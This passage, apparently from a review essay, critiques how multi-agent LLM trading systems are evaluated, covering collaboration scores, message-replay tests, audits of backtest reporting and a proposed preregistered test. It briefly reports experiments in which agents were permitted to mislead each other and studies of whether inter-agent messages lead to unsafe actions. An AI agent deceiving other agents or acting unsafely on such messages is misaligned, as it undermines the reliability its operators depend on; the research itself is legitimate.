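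High scores can be misleading too, as two rounds with a perfect score of 1 show. On 14 April, Gemini's trading specialist recommended buying more Bitcoin. After input from the news specialist, the analyst and the critic, the manager left the Bitcoin position unchanged and halved another holding. On 11 May, Qwen's analyst and critic both asked for smaller positions, and the critic also asked for less leverage. The manager cited their reports, sought a second opinion from the trading specialist, and then bought with the leverage originally proposed.

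A citation is weak evidence of influence because the manager has to fill in a form that lists supporting and opposing evidence. It can cite a warning without acting on it. Even in Gemini's case, where the plan changed, the manager might have dropped the Bitcoin purchase if it had reconsidered without any new reports.

### Why steady scores can still be wrong

Zhao and colleagues also checked how often two models swapped places in the rankings from one day to the next. Four models make six pairs, which gives 180 comparisons over 30 daily steps. Pairs swapped places 29 times when ranked by return and only twice when ranked by collaboration score. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that scores of this kind allow more consistent comparisons.

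Part of the difference comes from how the rankings are calculated. Each day's collaboration score is an average over all rounds so far, so by the third week one more day can hardly change it. A total return doesn't settle in this way, because one bad day can wipe out weeks of gains. The steady collaboration ranking does suggest that the models have lasting habits, but it doesn't show that the score measures teamwork, since the average length of a manager's messages might be just as steady.

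The confidence intervals have a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues calculated the 95% interval for DeepSeek's score, 0.783 to 0.830, by resampling rounds from one account, so it doesn't show how much the score would change in a new run.

Miyazaki and colleagues provide a clearer example of a measure that is steady but a poor guide to usefulness. In their team for Japanese stocks, they used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the sector agent's text resembled each analyst's report. The standard deviation of the similarity scores across 50 runs was below 0.002. With detailed instructions, the similarity was 0.514 for the company reports analyst, 0.476 for the financial figures analyst and 0.419 for the price analyst. Yet of the three, only the price analyst's removal lowered the team's Sharpe ratio.

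The measure worked better for comparing two versions of the same analyst. The price analyst's similarity rose from 0.397 with brief instructions to 0.419 with detailed ones, and its contribution to the Sharpe ratio also rose.

### Five traders who can talk

An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University included many more runs. Shi and Hollifield (2025), in *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation*, had five GPT-4o-mini agents trade from January 2024 to September 2025. Every month, each agent wrote a formula for choosing among ten stocks from their prices and trading volumes, and agents with better returns received more capital. The agents never made a joint decision, so they were closer to rival traders at one firm than to an agent team. Shi and Hollifield varied how they could communicate:

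- Isolated agents saw only their own results.
- Leaderboard agents also saw a monthly ranking.
- Collaborative agents held two rounds of discussion a month, with instructions to improve together.
- A fourth group combined the collaborative discussion with the leaderboard.
- Competitive agents held discussions too, but saw the ranking and the top three agents' formulas, and had permission to mislead each other.

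They ran each structure 30 times on each of three groups of stocks. The table gives average total returns with 95% intervals:

| Structure | Technology | Mixed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 95.1% ± 2.8 | 38.1% ± 2.2 | 72.0% ± 1.8 |
| Leaderboard | 105.6% ± 4.3 | 41.1% ± 1.9 | 69.7% ± 2.1 |
| Collaborative | 99.9% ± 5.6 | 47.2% ± 2.3 | 72.7% ± 1.6 |
| Collaborative with leaderboard | 114.9% ± 8.2 | 46.7% ± 4.1 | 77.5% ± 4.0 |
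| Competitive | 116.5% ± 6.3 | 46.7% ± 2.4 | 73.4% ± 2.0 |

On mixed stocks, all three structures with discussion outperformed isolated agents by about 9 points. On finance stocks, no gain was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Shi and Hollifield conclude that collaborative discussion suits stable markets and competitive discussion suits volatile ones. But on mixed stocks, the collaborative agents led the competitive ones by only half a point, well within the margin of error.

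On technology stocks, the competitive agents led the collaborative ones by 16.6 points, or about 3.9 standard errors. Randomness in the model is unlikely to explain that lead, but it may not come from the competitive discussion. Collaborative agents did almost as well once they could see the leaderboard, and the competitive agents could also copy successful formulas. The two structures also weren't fully separate, since Shi and Hollifield write that collaborative agents saw no rankings, but the prompt they print gives each agent its own rank.

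The agents that talked also kept written lessons from one month to the next, which gave them another advantage over the isolated agents. An isolated agent received its previous formula and its recent results, and it might have done as well as the others if it had written notes to itself. All the runs cover the same 21 months.

The agents' holdings became more alike in every structure. Among isolated agents trading technology stocks, the average correlation between holdings rose from 0.19 in the first month to 0.87 in the last, almost the same as among competitive agents. Agents in the artificial markets also came to act alike without copying each other.

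### A score for the conversation

Shi and Hollifield rated the discussions with a score from *CORE* (2025), the product of three factors: the variety of the messages, how rarely phrases recur, and how much each message differs in meaning from the one before. None of these depends on whether a message is correct or useful, so five agents that keep repeating a correct warning could score lower than five that each raise a new but irrelevant point.

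The correlation between this score and returns was 0.04. Shi and Hollifield conclude that sophisticated discussions don't guarantee better performance. A calculation from nine averages, one for each combination of three discussion structures and three groups of stocks, gives the same correlation. With nine points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.69, so the relationship could be fairly strong in either direction.

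The calculation also mixes markets with very different returns. Technology stocks returned far more than mixed stocks under every structure, which hides any smaller effect of the discussions. Comparing structures only within each market gives a correlation of about −0.57, which is also indistinguishable from zero. A better test would take the 270 runs with discussions and compare individual runs within each structure and market.

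The scores may contain an error. In all nine cases, the discussion score for the first month matches that month's correlation between the agents' holdings to three decimal places. These are different quantities, so one set of numbers was probably copied over the other by mistake.

### Poor measures and noisy returns

If a collaboration score doesn't track returns, the score may not measure what matters, or the returns may be too noisy to reflect it. The noise in LiveMACE is large enough to hide even a strong relationship. If lasting differences between teams accounted for 10% of the variance in their monthly returns, a perfect measure of those differences would have a correlation of only √0.1, or 0.32, with returns. Researchers would need about 76 independent teams for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. For the four teams in LiveMACE, the correlation between collaboration scores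 and gains over single agents is 0.28, and it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the Carnegie Mellon results on technology stocks. The competitive agents clearly earned more there, but the collaborative agents had the higher final discussion score, 0.263 against 0.217. If those scores are correct, they do not reflect whatever made the competitive agents earn more.

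Both explanations hold, because LiveMACE's measure also has a flaw that longer tests wouldn't fix. A manager that cites a warning and then ignores it still gets full marks.

### Replaying a decision with one message changed

A more direct test is to replay a decision with one message removed or changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, defines the effect of an event *e* as

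$$\Delta U(e) = U(\tau) - U(\tau\text{ without }e)$$

where *τ* is the original run and *U* scores its outcome. The researcher removes the event and reruns everything that follows. For a trading team, *U* could be the size of the position the manager chooses. That avoids the noise in returns, because the manager's choice is known before the market moves.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which studies whether messages between agents lead to unsafe actions, offers useful controls. It freezes the situation before an agent acts, then delivers the original message, hides it, replaces it with neutral text of the same length, changes the sender's label, or delivers it after the agent has committed to an action. Part of the experiment repeats the original prompt unchanged to show how much decisions vary by chance.

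A researcher could replay Qwen's decision of 11 May in this way:

| What the manager receives | What the replay tests |
|---|---|
| The critic's original report, several times | How much the decision varies by chance |
| No report from the critic | Whether the report matters |
| Neutral text of the same length | Whether its content matters |
| The same report under another agent's name | Whether the sender matters |
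| A report that recommends a larger position | Whether the decision follows the advice |

Suppose the manager puts an average of 14% of the account into a coin over 20 replays with the critic's warning, and 20% over 20 replays with neutral text instead. If the positions have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 1.9, so the warning very probably reduced the position. If both averages were 14%, the test would show no sign of an effect, even if the manager cited the warning every time.

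The replacement message has to be believable. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten changes to a model's reasoning had little effect on its decisions, and that the model tended to ignore or correct text that didn't fit. Alternatives the model generated itself in the same context often had much larger effects. The experiment changed a model's own reasoning, not messages from other agents, but a clumsy fake report could also be ignored, which would make a specialist seem less influential than it is.

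A safer method is to change the specialist's information and let it write its own report. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) does this in question-answering tasks, changing a fact given to one agent while keeping the other agent's input the same. If the second agent's answer changes to match, the information must have come through the message. In a trading team, this method would test whether a manager used its news specialist, whereas Wang's swapped headlines tested whether an agent used the news.

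Removing a report only from the manager's prompt can miss indirect effects, because the analyst or critic may already have repeated its contents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes replaying the log up to the removed agent's first message, then having the remaining agents generate the rest again. Comparing the results of both tests would show how much of a report's influence passes through other agents.

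*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to divide credit among seven trading agents. The researchers run the team with different subsets of agents and calculate each agent's Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the team could be assembled. Suppose a trader scores 0.5 with only a news analyst, 0.8 with only a price analyst, 1.0 with both and zero with neither. The news analyst adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives the price analyst 0.65.

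HiveMind calculates these values from Sharpe ratios over five trading days. An annualised ratio over such a short period has a standard error of about 7.1, so an agent's value could depend heavily on luck, although some of the noise cancels because every subset trades on the same days. Every five trading days, the system finds the agent with the lowest value and rewrites its prompt if the value is below a threshold. This raised returns on all four stocks in both test periods. But the experiment did not test rewriting a randomly chosen agent's prompt, so the benefit may come from the rewriting rather than from identifying the weakest agent.

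A message that clearly changes a decision may make it worse. *SwarmSafe-Delta* therefore also tests how agents respond to recommendations known to be safe or risky. A trading experiment could put a wrong account balance in one specialist's report and count how often the team catches the error, then repeat the test with a correct warning that contradicts the other reports. A team that works well should reject the wrong balance and still act on the correct warning.

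## What audits of the published studies find missing

To judge a reported return, a reader needs to know how the builders ran the test. Six reviews from 2026 examined how much published studies disclose about this. All six found large gaps, but their estimates of the size differ.

### Eighteen studies and six threats

Xu and colleagues chose 18 papers: 13 trading systems (including TradingAgents, FinCon, FinMem and HedgeAgents), one benchmark, two market simulators and two proposals for frameworks. They judged each paper on six threats to a valid result, which makes 108 judgments. Twenty of these don't apply, such as trading costs in an artificial market. For the other 88, they recorded whether the paper reports everything a minimum standard requires, part of it, or nothing:

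| Threat | Minimum standard | All | Part | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When each kind of input became available and how orders were filled | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | Each model's version and a training cutoff before the test, or another control | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | How and when the builders chose them, and what happens to companies that disappear | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Costs | The size of the commission and of at least one other trading cost | 0 | 7 | 7 |
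| Selection and runs | A separate final test or a correction for multiple attempts, plus at least three full runs | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Market periods | Separate results for at least two defined periods | 4 or 6 | 8 or 6 | 2 |

The last row has two sets of figures because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract, main text and conclusion list four studies that meet the standard for market periods: HedgeAgents, the benchmark InvestorBench, and two cryptocurrency agents, CryptoTrade and FS-ReasoningAgent. Its results table and chart list six, adding FinCon and a system called TiMi. Four is the better figure, because neither addition meets the standard as written. FinCon defines only one volatile period, and TiMi's four cases differ in the assets traded, not the period.

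The zeros partly reflect strict marking, because a paper has to meet the standard in every experiment where it applies. MarketSenseAI, a stock-picking system, comes fairly close to meeting the timing standard. It updates company accounts when quarterly reports come out and trades on month-end signals during the following month. It is still marked partial because its builders don't say when the company descriptions it uses to find similar firms became available.

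Other partial ratings hide bigger problems. CryptoTrade justifies its choice of coins with market values from 2 June 2024, although its main tests use data from 2023. It explains the training cutoff of GPT-3.5 but not those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which it also tests.

None of the 14 relevant papers describes rebuilding a historical list of companies or handling those that left the market. None of the 16 papers judged on selection applied a correction for multiple attempts, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio. In eight of the ten papers that used real prices and gave complete dates, every continuous test was shorter than a year.

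We can't infer from these counts how common the gaps are across the field, because Xu and colleagues picked the papers by hand to compare different designs. They also refined their criteria while reading and didn't rerun any system. A builder may have taken a precaution without mentioning it, so a gap in reporting doesn't prove that a result is biased, and a fully documented backtest can still contain a leak.

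### Does TradingAgents control for model memory?

Xu and colleagues found nothing about model memory in the TradingAgents paper, but Nguyen and Pham, who scored eight trading systems on five criteria, credit TradingAgents with controlling for it.

Both judgments can be right because they use different criteria. Nguyen and Pham look for a test that comes after the model's training, either as the main test or as an added one. Xu and colleagues require the paper itself to document each model's version and cutoff. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the TradingAgents backtest began in January 2024. These dates offer some protection against leaks from the training data, even though the builders didn't present them as a safeguard.

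Nguyen and Pham's other criteria are an asset list that reflects the index at the time, results for several separate periods, returns after costs, and coverage of different market conditions. No system meets more than two of the five. FinCon, HedgeAgents, QuantAgents and the single agent FinAgent each meet two. TradingAgents, ContestTrade and another agent team, FinVision, each meet one, and FinMem meets none.

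Some of these scores are doubtful. Nguyen and Pham credit FinCon, but not FinMem, with controlling for memorization, although both ran on GPT-4 Turbo and their test periods began within a day of each other in October 2022. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to at least April 2023, so FinCon should also fail by Nguyen and Pham's criterion. They also write that StockBench models trading costs, but StockBench charged none.

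### How many studies deduct trading costs?

Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, checked 30 studies for the information a reader would need to reproduce or stress-test a result. Their summary combines full and partial reporting, which makes the studies look better than they are. Counting the individual ratings in their tables separates the two:

| What the study reports | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
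|---|---|---|---|
| Dated periods or control of when data became available | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| A test on held-out data | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| When orders are filled | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Code, prompts, data or model versions | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Trading costs or turnover | 0 | 14 | 16 |

All 14 studies that Yao and Zheng count as covering costs or turnover do so incompletely. These figures are provisional, since Zhang (2026) reports in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* that a later version of the review withholds its counts pending author validation.

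Zhang's audit was the most carefully controlled of these, because it fixed the list of 91 papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses before any paper was coded. Language models did the coding and had to support each code with a quotation, which a program then searched for in the paper. A second coder, who couldn't see the first results, recoded 18 papers and agreed on 89% to 100% of them, depending on the field. The program confirmed only that the quoted text was in the paper, so the coder could still have misinterpreted it.

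The reviews give very different figures for trading costs:

| Review | Standard | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, studies found up to 9 March 2026 | An explicit cost model | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Xia and colleagues, studies found from then to 30 September 2026 | An explicit cost model | 46 of 61 (75%) |
| Yao and Zheng | At least partial reporting of costs or turnover | 14 of 30 (47%) |
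| Xu and colleagues | At least partial reporting of costs | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Zhang | Any trading cost deducted | 37 of 75 (49%) |
| Zhang | Costs modelled from market data | 7 of 75 (9%) |

About half of the studies mention costs, but far fewer model them well. The jump from 5% to 75% in Xia and colleagues' survey is harder to interpret. Newer studies may report costs more often, but Xia and colleagues also changed their method, checking the coding of a sample of the earlier papers in detail and coding the later ones in a single pass. They warn that both the search and the depth of coding could have affected the rates.

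Reviewers can also disagree about the same paper. Yao and Zheng found that CryptoTrade did not account for trading costs, while Xu and colleagues found that it included a proportional fee. The reviews also aren't independent, since TradingAgents, FinMem and FinCon appear in several of them.

### Memory, repeated attempts and missing companies

Zhang reports that 98% of papers whose tests may overlap with the model's training data do nothing to control for it. This figure is high almost by definition, because the group excludes every paper whose test is known to come after the training cutoff, and therefore nearly all papers that used a post-cutoff or live test as their control. A more useful figure is that 21 of the 75 papers with a trading test (28%) used at least one of the three controls Zhang looked for: a test after the cutoff, a live test, or a model trained only on text from before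 the test period.

Of the 75 papers, 30 reported a number of trials or a result corrected for multiple attempts. Zhang had predicted that fewer than 10% would report how many configurations the builders tried. But 13 of the 30 counted only repeated runs of one configuration, which doesn't show how many alternatives the builders rejected. Only seven papers reported a corrected result, and only five included trading costs, controlled for memory and reported a number of trials.

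The audit can't show that weak tests produce higher returns. Zhang tried to compare Sharpe ratios between papers with and without trading costs, but only 13 papers had a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and only two of those left out costs. Zhang sells research tools in this area but has published the codes and quotations so that others can check them.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest review, *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*. They searched 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 for discussion of five kinds of bias. They found look-ahead bias discussed in 26.8% of the papers and survivorship bias in 1.2%, or about two papers. Many of the papers don't test trading, and a paper about extracting figures from company reports may have little reason to discuss survivorship bias. But they counted any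 discussion of a bias, so the share of papers that controlled for it may be even lower.

### What reviewers want builders to report

Zhang proposes six lines that would let a reader judge a trading result in about a minute:

1. the dates of the test and the number of assets
2. the main model, its training cutoff and whether the test came later
3. how the builders calculated costs, and the cost at which the advantage disappears
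4. how many strategies, prompts or configurations they tried
5. a statistic corrected for that number
6. a comparison with a benchmark or with random trades of a similar kind

This list is short enough for builders to adopt, but it leaves out repeated runs and the rule for choosing assets. Xu and colleagues' longer protocol covers both, and the evidence it requires depends on the claim. For example, builders who report only how their team of agents did on five named stocks don't need a historical list of the whole market, provided they chose the five without using information from the test period.

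Kong and colleagues would treat their requirements as pass or fail. A backtest that fails any of them could serve as a stress test or proof of concept, but not as evidence that the system would make money in use. Two requirements concern the model's explanations and confidence. Testers should give the agent scrambled or irrelevant inputs and check that it doesn't respond with a detailed story and a confident trade. They should also let it decline to trade without marking it wrong. Kong and colleagues' five biases don't include choosing the best of many configurations, so a backtest could pass even if its return came from that selection.

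Critics might object that such rules slow early research and favour wealthy institutions, since accurate historical data is expensive. Kong and colleagues answer that researchers without the data should make a narrower claim. That answer works well for a small research group, which can still publish its design and call its backtest exploratory.

The six protocols of Ye and colleagues, labelled P1 to P6, would also set minimum evidence for each kind of claim. As harbourfrontquant quotes them, the protocols should let a reader tell whether a paper offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a claim that the system is ready for use, or evidence that it can trade by itself. Ye and colleagues add that a clean test wouldn't solve every problem. For instance, a model that states 80% confidence isn't necessarily right 80% of the time, so its confidence is a poor basis for deciding how much to buy.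 They would use language models only to extract information from documents, and leave forecasts, position sizes and orders to separate programs.

### Which control answers which threat

Builders often use a control against one threat as if it covered another. Each of these controls leaves something open:

| Control | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding each input until it became available | Timing leaks | Memory leaks |
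| Testing after the training cutoff | Memory leaks, if the stated cutoff is correct | Timing leaks, and performance in earlier markets |
| Hiding names and dates | Easy recall of what happened | Recognition from other clues |
| Using the index membership of the time | Survivorship bias | Reporting only the assets that did well |
| Charging a flat fee | Profits that commissions would wipe out | The gap between buying and selling prices, price impact and the cost of model calls |
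| Repeating the run | A lucky run | A lucky configuration or market period |
| Deflating the Sharpe ratio | Picking the best of the recorded trials | Unrecorded trials and every kind of leak |
| Testing several market periods | A strategy that suits only one kind of market | Periods picked for their results |
| Testing live | Timing and memory leaks | Luck over a short period |
| Adding a single-agent baseline | Crediting teamwork with gains from the model or data | Gains from a larger computing budget |

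### A test of "this team trades better than one agent"

Suppose that, at the end of 2026, builders want to test whether their team trades better than a single agent. They could develop both versions on 2024, replay 2025 and 2026 as the final test, and then run both live through 2027 with simulated money. Before starting on 2025, they would publish a dated document with these choices:

| Item | Choice |
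|---|---|
| Claim | The team earns more than the single agent in 2025–2027, and 3 percentage points a year is the smallest advantage worth claiming |
| Score | Yearly return after trading costs and model bills, minus the part explained by market exposure |
| Model | One open model with a stated training cutoff in 2023, used for every role and for the single agent |
| Assets | The 50 largest companies in the S&P 500 at the start of each year, including any that later fail |
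| Trading | A decision after every fifth close, filled at the next open, with a charge of 10 basis points |
| Computing | The same total amount of text read and written per decision |
| Development | Ten configurations of each version on 2024, with the best average of each going forward unchanged |
| Runs | 13 one-year runs per version in each of the three years |

The builders can keep using the same copy of an open model through 2027, but the result may not hold for a newer model. They should also ask the model about events in 2025 and 2026, because its stated training cutoff can be wrong.

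The team and the single agent need the same amount of tuning. If the builders tried ten configurations of the team and only one of the single agent, the team would have an unfair advantage. Each version enters the final test with one configuration, so the builders don't need to correct for multiple attempts there.

A third version would help show whether any advantage comes from the agents' discussions. It would use the same agents and computing budget, but the agents wouldn't see each other's messages. Each would propose a portfolio, and a program would average the proposals. If this version earned as much as the full team, the advantage would come from combining several opinions rather than from discussion.

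If returns vary between runs as much as those of Wang's single agents, about 37 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point advantage. Thirteen runs a year make 39, and the difference between the averages then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 4.6^2}{39}} \approx 1.04 \text{ points}$$

Before the final test, the builders should measure the standard deviation of their own scores on 2024 data and adjust the number of runs accordingly. The three versions would make about 5,850 decisions in total and cost roughly $2,900 to $11,700 at the prices Nguyen and Pham estimate for a seven-agent team.

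During the test, the builders would log:

- every prompt, reply and tool result, with the time at which each input became available
- every note an agent writes to memory, and when an agent reads it again
- every order, fill price and charge
- the model version and the amount of text used per decision
- every configuration tried on 2024, including the abandoned ones
- failed or restarted runs, and any departure from the published plan

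The 95% interval for the team's advantage would extend about 2 points either side of the estimate, so the builders can decide in advance how to interpret the result:

| Example result | 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +3.5 points | 1.5 to 5.5 | The team earned more in these three years |
| +1.5 points | −0.5 to 3.5 | Undecided |
| +0.5 points | −1.5 to 2.5 | Evidence against an advantage of 3 points |
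| −3.0 points | −5.0 to −1.0 | The single agent earned more |

If the team had no advantage, the test would have about an 80% chance of ruling out an advantage of 3 points. It should also count against the claim if the team leads in 2025 and 2026 but not in 2027, because the builders may have designed it knowing how the earlier years turned out. The same is true if the team leads only before costs, because it then doesn't trade better in any way that would matter to an investor.

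Even the first result in the table would show only that the team earned more in those years, because the interval covers only the model's randomness. If the team's advantage also varies by 5 points from year to year, as in the earlier example, the standard error is about 3.1 points, and the team would need a lead of about 6 points a year to support a general claim that it trades better. Detecting a general advantage of 3 points with the same 80% chance of success would take about 25 years. The builders could shorten this by testing in more markets. Three years in each of four markets would cut the standard error to about 1.5 points, provided the team's luck in each market was unrelated to its luck in the others.
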